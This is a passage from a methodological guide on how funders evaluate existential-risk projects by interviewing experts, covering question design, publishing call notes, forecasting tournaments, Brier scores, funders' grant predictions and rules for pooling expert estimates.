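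Zoe Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has supplied much of the money for existential-risk work. Roughly 20 people reviewed the paper, and the authors had picked about half of them for their scepticism. Cremer wrote that many engaged fairly but others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told the authors privately that criticising central figures could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some readers agreed with the paper but asked not to be named. Cremer said she did not know whether the fears were warranted.

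Several funders replied below the post. One promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions when making funding decisions. Another wrote that whoever had issued the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the fund was interested in paying for critiques. A less sympathetic reader thought the hostile reaction was mainly due to the paper relying more on assertion than argument, and asked whether the threat to funding was real.

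The post gives one side's account of private conversations with unnamed people, and it does not establish that any funder punished a critic. But even an unfounded fear of losing funding can distort interviews, because researchers may decline to talk or soften what they say. The funders' replies are good evidence of their own intentions but weak evidence that such fears are rare, since frightened people are unlikely to confide in them. The evaluator can partly address this by offering to withhold critics' names from the funder as well as the public.

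### Asking the questions

The order of the questions matters because each answer can influence later ones. A sequence for the safety officer in the laboratory example might be:

1. "Would you or your employer gain or lose if this scheme got funding?"
2. "What have you done yourself that bears on it?"
3. "When a laboratory changed its training, what did you see happen?"
4. "What do you conclude from that about this scheme, and which step are you least sure of?"
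5. "What have you heard from other people, and how did they know?"
6. "If 100 laboratories adopted the scheme, in how many would infections fall by at least a quarter within five years? Please give a low figure, a high figure and your best guess."
7. "Imagine that five years have passed and the scheme has failed. What went wrong?"
8. "Another expert gave a much lower figure, for this reason. Is there anything in it?"
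9. "What could you learn in the next year that would halve your estimate, or double it?"
10. "Who understands this well and would disagree with you?"

Questions 3 to 5 separate what the expert saw from what they inferred and what they heard, which run together in ordinary conversation.

The expert gives a figure at question 6 before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise they may move towards the first number they hear, and the evaluator will mistake this for independent agreement. The evaluator should write down the figure immediately, then record beside it any change the expert makes after question 8, and the reason. A change prompted by a new fact is more useful than one prompted by a famous person's name.

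Question 7 assumes the scheme fails, so an expert can describe the failure without seeming rude about its proposers. Asking "Could this fail?" would probably produce a polite "Of course, anything could." The evaluator can use the answers to question 9 to decide what to investigate next, and can turn some of them into forecasting questions. If nothing observable would change the expert's mind, their estimate probably rests on a general outlook, and the evaluator should record that.

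Leading questions can inflate approval even when every answer is honest. If the evaluator asks, "Would this fill an important gap?", an expert may say yes because the gap is important, without considering whether the scheme would fill it. The evaluator then records that the expert "supports the scheme". Mentioning the funder's enthusiasm or describing only the benefits inflates approval further.

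Politeness adds to the effect. In the earlier example, the evaluator spoke to 18 supporters and 14 sceptics. If half of the sceptics say something kind to avoid an awkward call, 25 of the 32 interviewees, or 78 per cent, will sound favourable, although support in the field is only 30 per cent. Because an approving answer is then only twice as likely from a supporter as from a sceptic, it should move the evaluator only modestly. Specific criticism deserves more attention, though it may come from a supporter who has noticed a fault that the organisers can fix.

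Experts have less room to be polite when comparing projects. An evaluator can describe five projects without saying which one is under review and ask the expert to rank them, or ask how the expert would spend the same money on laboratory safety. If the expert calls a training scheme under review "very interesting" but ranks it fourth, the ranking is a clearer answer than the comment.

### Notes and approval

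Beckstead published notes from many of his conversations, each giving the purpose of the call, why he had chosen that person, and a summary. For example, he chose David Denkenberger for a conversation about food in a global catastrophe because Baum had recommended him, and he chose Baum for another conversation partly because they already knew each other. Beckstead usually recorded the call, wrote notes and sent them to the other participants, who could correct them or refuse publication.

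He was following GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* (2012), which explains how the charity evaluator, from which Open Philanthropy later separated, arrived at the procedure. At first GiveWell sometimes asked for permission to publish only after a conversation, and a few people objected that they had spoken frankly and now felt "ambushed". It began asking in the email that arranged the call, and promised to remove anything confidential and to withhold the notes altogether if the person preferred. It also asked to record the call for internal use only, because the idea of publishing recordings generally made people uncomfortable. Interviewees disliked full transcripts because they had to read and edit so much, so a staff member wrote short summaries instead.

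If interviewees approve the notes of a call, they can correct misunderstandings before these influence a decision, and other researchers can use the notes without repeating the call. Approval also makes experts answerable for what they said. But an expert who knows that colleagues will read the notes may avoid naming a weak organisation, and can later delete the most critical sentence. Beckstead's published recording of a call with a new charity omits a passage about second-hand opinions of the charity. The omission was fair to the charity, but a donor might have wanted to hear the passage.

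It is uncertain how much candour is lost when conversations are recorded or published. GiveWell suspected that recording its board meetings for publication had slightly harmed the discussions, and stopped publishing the audio after its August 2020 meeting. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's programme staff tended not to publish notes from talks with close contacts, which were sometimes sensitive and depended on a lot of context. These are impressions from people who ran the interviews, who can't easily observe what an interviewee would have said off the record.

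Writing for publication can take a lot of staff time. SoGive, which advises major donors, already took notes on its calls with 10 to 30 charities a year, but Sanjay (2024), in *Should SoGive publish more notes from calls with charities?*, said that publishing them would take considerable extra time, partly because published documents have to meet a higher standard. Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk that still gave only a broad outline of Open Philanthropy's reasons.

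Publication has declined since then. GiveWell announced in *Notes from Research Conversations* (2023) that it would publish full notes less often because its grant pages now explained most of its reasoning. Coefficient Giving wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it had once published notes from nearly every expert conversation, but that this openness "didn't scale well". Outsiders reading about a recent grant will therefore usually have to trust the funder's summary of what experts said.

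An evaluator can make two records of a call with an expert. The first is a private record, written the same day, of the expert's original figures, their interests, how the evaluator found them, and whether each claim came from observation, inference or hearsay. The second is a short summary for the expert to approve and the funder to publish. If the expert removes something that affected the decision, the published report should say that it relies partly on confidential information, without revealing what was removed. The expert needs to know about both records before the call.

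### The FAR AI interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, shows how much a careful set of interviews can establish. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to collect opinions that people shared over lunch but had never written down. He asked the experts what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others.

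McLean looked for people with different opinions and backgrounds, for senior people, and for people he could easily reach. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation in the field, was available, although many of the interviewees criticised it. The sample can therefore show how people who accept the basic concern disagree, but not whether computer scientists in general accept it. The interviews were also more likely to include criticism of the institute's work than a defence of it.

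McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, and he warned readers to interpret his counts with that in mind. Of the 17 people he interviewed, seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight were not necessarily opposed, so support could have been anywhere from 7 (41 per cent) to 15 (88 per cent). The count does show that at least seven people accepted the story and thought it important enough to discuss.

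A count of "yes" answers can combine different claims. McLean reported that seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and four expected something quite different. But two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on AI that resembles language models however likely it was, because researchers could study those models now. That is advice about research, so an evaluator who needed a forecast should have asked a follow-up question. The wording of the questions also changed during the project, and some respondents rejected McLean's definition of human-level AI and answered a question they preferred.

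McLean asked interviewees to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. This is a good way to collect possible routes to success. Eight people mentioned technical solutions and seven mentioned regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Because the question assumed success, the answers cannot show that any of these routes would work. A funder choosing between them would also need to ask how each might fail.

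Interviewers often stop when new conversations produce no new themes, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. By then they have probably heard the common views of the people they can reach, but they may have missed less common ones. If one expert in ten would raise a particular objection and the evaluator interviews 17 at random, there is about a 17 per cent chance (0.9¹⁷) that none of them raises it. If everyone who would raise it has declined to talk, more interviews with willing experts will not uncover it.

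A theme can also come up in every interview and still be wrong. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, recalled that many people had once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. By the time of the interviews, many expected it to resemble a language model. An interviewer in the AlphaGo years could have kept interviewing experts until nobody said anything new and still have recorded mainly what they were excited about at the time.

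## How accurate experts have been

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so an evaluator also needs to know how often similar experts have been right. The best evidence comes from experts' written forecasts that someone later compared with the outcome. Such records now exist for technology, laboratory work and grants, but nearly all concern events a few years after the forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

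Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a probability of 70 per cent to each of 100 events, about 70 should happen. Someone can be well calibrated and still know very little. Suppose a funder renews half of its grants. A person who says "50 per cent" about every grant will be perfectly calibrated, but the funder learns nothing about which ones deserve renewal. This person's forecasts lack resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

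The Brier score reflects both qualities. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that doesn't counts as 0, and the score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a safety officer makes two forecasts about the imagined training scheme for virus laboratories:

- 80 per cent that the first course starts on time, and it does: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
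- 30 per cent that the ministry pays for a second course, and it does: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

The officer's score is the average, 0.265, on a scale from 0 for being certain and right every time to 1 for being certain and wrong every time. Always saying "50 per cent" would score 0.25, slightly better than the officer did, but two forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

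The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to compare experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

The paper *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then debated in online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could change their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone could revise again. Participants could also earn money by persuading others.

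In the questions below, a catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The others come from Williams, who compares superforecasters with the tournament's specialists in biological risk.

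| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Measured in percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 100 times the superforecasters'. A project that removed 1 per cent of that risk would reduce the chance of extinction by one basis point on the experts' estimate and by a hundredth of a basis point on the superforecasters', so a funder's decision could depend entirely on which group it believed.

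*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that they may be wrong. This is reasonable for someone who needs a number and has nothing better. But if two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. They think participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when no result would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most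 worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The format may also have been partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another doubted that people could discuss such complex subjects well in comment threads and would have preferred calls. An evaluator who talks to experts directly avoids some of these problems, but the tournament provides no evidence on whether calls would have led to more agreement or better forecasts.

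The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Only seven of the 14 specialists in biological risk completed the final survey, so the expert median of 1 per cent for engineered pathogens is based on seven people's forecasts.

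Experts and superforecasters largely agreed on the earlier steps towards a biological catastrophe. Williams reports that the median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. Experts expected more biological attacks on that scale (3.4 against 2), but fewer that kill at least 100,000 people. The experts still gave higher probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for the separate pathways. Or the experts may have been thinking of a pathway that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. An evaluator who finds a similar mismatch in an interview should ask the expert which pathway accounts for the rest of the risk.

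The wording of a question can also greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In a personal comment below the announcement, a member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this. An evaluator can ask for the same estimate in both forms and ask about any difference.

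The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the concerned participants, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The participants worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. Such questions cannot settle what will happen by 2100, but they allow some of each side's expectations to be checked much sooner.

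### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the people ranked 50th and 43rd out of 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the third percentile of participants.

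However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An evaluator can work out what the trend implies before an interview and then ask the expert why the trend would break. If the expert has no reason, the trend is probably the better forecast.

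Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
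| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we score the Olympiad forecast as a yes-or-no question, 2.3 per cent scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and 8.6 per cent scores 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts were less surprised on all four questions, but the questions are not independent tests, because faster AI progress in general would have affected all of them.

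Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. An evaluator therefore cannot improve expert forecasts by always adjusting them in one direction.

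The more accurate forecasters did not share a view about existential risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for giving accurate short-term forecasters more weight on long-term questions. It does not show that short-term skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions are a small sample and nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

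### Risk under stated conditions

An evaluator usually wants to know how a risk would change if somebody did something about it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked questions of this kind in a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their forecasts for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, an event far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

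| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would stop users from getting round their models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. Going from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is a relative risk reduction of 68 per cent. An evaluator needs this kind of number, but it is the experts' opinion about a hypothetical world, and nobody has compared it with an outcome.

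Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already crossed this threshold, in results from April 2025. Within months of the survey, the typical forecast had proved wrong by about five years or more.

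If the experts meant what they said, this discovery should have raised their estimate for 2028 towards 1.5 per cent. After the threshold had been crossed, the institute asked 77 other experts and superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the two surveys used different samples, the second event is somewhat broader, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. But it is a reason to doubt that people's answers about a hypothetical predict what they will believe when it comes true.

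### A randomised trial that experts predicted

The later survey was mainly about the result of an experiment that was still under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models, and the other could use both. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks.

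Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The language-model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with both a modest reduction and more than a doubling.

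Before the results were known to them, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the main outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, give these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
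| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians were the most accurate, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then those of the virologists, who know the work best. Of the 15 respondents who were most accurate across a wider set of 12 questions about the trial and its results, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

Few people succeeded, so how far off each group of forecasters was depends partly on chance. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 3 to 14 per cent without language models and about 2 to 13 per cent with them. The superforecasters predicted 8 per cent without language models, which is well within the interval, and 16 per cent with them, which is too high. Both of the virologists' predictions are well outside the intervals.

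The ranking changes if the forecasts are compared on how much AI would multiply the success rate. The superforecasters' medians imply that it would double success, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third (40/30 = 1.33). The virologists' ratio is closer to the result for the main outcome, where success was slightly lower with AI, and very close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters still did better in percentage points, since they predicted a gain of 8 points and the virologists a gain of 10. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the choice of measure matters when an evaluator uses an interview to estimate a project's effect, because an expert may be wrong about how many laboratory staff make mistakes and still have a good sense of the fraction of mistakes that training would prevent.

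Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy comparison. The differences between groups were not statistically significant in their tests, though in more than 75 per cent of the samples they simulated from the data, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The forecasts also covered only one experiment, about a new technology, so they are weak evidence of how well a doctor would predict a clinical trial or an engineer would predict the test of a familiar machine.

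Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on the written troubleshooting test, but in the trial they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Raising every forecast about AI to correct the first mistake would have made the second one worse. It is safer for evaluators to ask separately what a tool can do and what people will achieve with it. The trial also covered only models available in mid-2025. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of 7 per cent with AI, and a repeat in 2030 to find 11 per cent.

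The trial had a small effect on beliefs about the danger itself. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. People who had predicted the trial well started with a median of 0.18 per cent, similar to everyone else's. In the first survey, a quarter of all respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. An experiment can narrow such a range, and respondents did agree more in the second survey, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts.

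### What funders expected of their grants

Grantmakers also make forecasts about the projects they fund, and two have published results for many of these forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) examined 2,850 predictions by staff at Open Philanthropy. By March 2022, 1,345 of them were ready to score, and staff had judged 743 to be true or false. In a typical prediction, staff gave a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries outside the UK by January 2018.

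The mean Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that staff could have earned by saying "50 per cent" every time. For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21. Most of the error came from poor resolution, as a standard way of dividing up the Brier score makes clear:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

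Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.25 when half of them do. Close to half did here. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The calibration error must then be about 0.004, since 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217. Staff were good at knowing how uncertain they were, but not at telling which grants would meet their targets. One likely reason is that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

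Open Philanthropy's staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain that something would happen. Predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Staff made more predictions about events they thought very unlikely. They gave these events an average probability of 6 per cent, and 12 per cent of them happened. Long-range forecasts were no less accurate than short-range ones, but this may be because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

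The figures may also overstate how accurate the predictions were. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt when the outcome was ambiguous. The 743 scored predictions are also not a random sample, because staff often left a prediction unscored until the grant came up for renewal.

GiveWell found a similar pattern in its own forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 grant forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that GiveWell's researchers gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance (17 per cent on average) happened 25 per cent of the time. In general, the researchers' probabilities were slightly too low for events they thought unlikely and slightly too high for events they thought likely.

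The researchers also found that they and their grantees were often optimistic about timelines. For example, in January 2022 they gave a 60 per cent chance that a clean-water programme would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness in GiveWell's own analysis by April 2023. By then, they had too little new data to update the analysis, so they could not score the forecast. Delays like this are a particular problem for an existential-risk project that has to be ready before a disaster.

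GiveWell mostly funds global health, and Open Philanthropy's forecasts covered many causes, including farm animal welfare. There is much less evidence about existential-risk grants in particular. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), one evaluator looked back at grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. The fund supports work on existential risk and other long-term problems.

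| Result, compared with expectations | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The write-up gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, but in the table 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent), with about 41 per cent of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information also succeeded, the rate would be 74 per cent. Outsiders would struggle to settle the true rate, because some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work. The evaluator relied mainly on brief searches of public information, and left out five more grants because of a possible conflict of interest.

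Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare significantly better. An evaluator can check this before making a grant, and doing so takes much less effort than interviewing another expert about the project's prospects. But a funder that backed only such applicants would never support anyone new to the work, and a fund that deliberately makes risky grants in the hope of a few large successes can expect some failures.

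In this review, a grant counts as successful if the grantee produced something. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000, and his grant was rated more successful than expected because his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The evaluator noted that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers or donors, or to some broader change in society. That was still uncertain and hard to measure. A funder can therefore see an excellent result and still not know whether the grant reduced existential risk.

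### What nobody has scored

Some of what people tell an evaluator about the laboratory training scheme will resemble forecasts with known results. Hundreds of scored predictions are relevant to whether the organisers will hire staff and meet their deadlines. For the claim that training would reduce mistakes, the nearest comparison is the trial with novices, a single experiment on a different kind of help. Experts have forecast the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. There is no record of how accurately anyone estimates how much such a scheme changes the chance of extinction.

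Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to get. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

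Low probabilities make experts' accuracy even harder to judge. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 0.01 per cent, and one expert says 0.01 per cent while another says 1 per cent. The second expert is wrong by a factor of 100, but the two experts' expected Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001. If both made the same forecasts about 100 independent disasters and none occurred, the evidence would favour the first expert by a factor of (0.9999/0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. That is weak evidence about a disagreement that changes the value of a project a hundredfold, and researchers do not have 100 independent existential hazards on which to compare forecasts.

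Even in 2100, nobody will be able to score a forecast of the training scheme's effect on extinction risk, because there will be no second world to compare with ours. The same is true of survey estimates of how much a nuclear policy would lower the risk of war.

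## Combining the opinions of several experts

No record shows who is best at estimating a project's effect on extinction risk, so an evaluator usually has to combine several experts' answers. The result depends on the rule for combining them, and how much to trust it depends on how much the experts have learned from one another.

### Three ways to pool the same answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pathogen this century at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent.

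| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 | 3.7% |
| Median | The middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0104, then 0.0104 / 1.0104 | 1.03% |

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1/9. To pool n answers by the geometric mean of odds, the evaluator multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability with odds/(1 + odds).

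The choice of rule can decide whether a project gets funded. A project that removed a hundredth of this risk would lower it by 3.7 basis points under the arithmetic mean, but by only about one under either of the other rules.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when the evaluator thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. If each has a one-third chance of being right, the probability of the catastrophe is 3.7 per cent. The highest answer accounts for 90 per cent of that figure, so anyone who uses the mean should first examine why that expert is so worried.

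The median protects against a wild guess or an answer from someone who misunderstood the question. If the most worried expert had said 50 per cent instead of 10, the median would still be 1 per cent. This is a drawback if that expert is the only one who has seen the relevant evidence, for example by working in a weapons programme.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors cancel in a geometric mean but not in an arithmetic one. But it is very sensitive to tiny answers. If the least worried expert had said one in a million, the pooled figure would have dropped from 1.03 to 0.10 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved. A single answer of zero makes the pooled figure zero. This is a serious drawback for questions about extinction, because the wording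 of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities.

An evaluator with no strong reason to prefer one rule can report the results of all three alongside each expert's answer. If the funder would make the same decision with any of the three results, nobody needs to work out which rule is best.

Pooling can also go wrong when the evaluator multiplies several estimates. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, points out that experts may place their uncertainty in different parts of a risk formula and still reach a similar conclusion. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 10 per cent and thinks a project would remove 0.1 per cent of it. Another puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and thinks the project would remove 10 per cent of it. Both expect a reduction of one basis point. But if the evaluator averages the two risks (5.05 per cent) and the two effects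 (also 5.05 per cent) before multiplying, the result is 25.5 basis points, far more than either expert expects.

Multiplying each expert's own figures before pooling the products is safer, but it works only when each expert can judge every step. If different experts supply different steps, the evaluator has to pool the figures for each step and multiply the results, and can then ask some of the experts whether the final figure looks plausible.

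### Delphi and IDEA

An evaluator can also try to improve the answers before pooling them. The Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, does this in rounds:

1. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the answers agree, where they differ, and why the outliers hold their views.
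3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Because the summary is anonymous, an expert who changes their mind has to respond to an argument rather than a famous name. The method is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. It contrasts this with an American assessment of five nuclear plants, in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

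Experts may also converge because they are tired of disagreeing. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of surgery for childbirth injuries, criticises committees and Delphi for trying to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement. This criticism is too harsh on versions of Delphi that keep the final spread of answers, but it is a good reason for an evaluator to keep the first-round answers as well.

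A newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows discussion without requiring agreement. The experts first investigate the question, clarify what it means and answer it privately. A facilitator then shows them how their answers compare, and they discuss their evidence and any differences in how they read the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst aggregates the second estimates mathematically.

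For a quantity, the question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The ends of the range come first because people who start with a best guess tend to make the range too narrow. The fourth part is usually left out when the question is about the probability of a single event.

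The answer to the fourth part lets an analyst put everyone's ranges on the same footing. To stretch a range to 80 per cent confidence, a simple rule is

new low = best guess − (best guess − low) × 80 / stated confidence

and likewise for the high end. Suppose a safety officer guesses that infections would fall in 40 of 100 laboratories that adopted the imagined training scheme, with a range of 30 to 60, and is 50 per cent confident in the range. The stretched range is 24 to 72. Without this step, the officer's range would look narrower than that of a colleague who said "25 to 70" and was 80 per cent confident, although the two are almost equally uncertain.

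Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish outbreaks, turtle strandings and water temperature. The pooled group estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates. Discussion removed ambiguities in the questions and improved the estimates further.

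This is good evidence for asking several people and letting them answer twice. The study compared individuals with groups and earlier answers with later ones, so it does not show how much IDEA would improve on six careful interviews.

### Cooke's classical model

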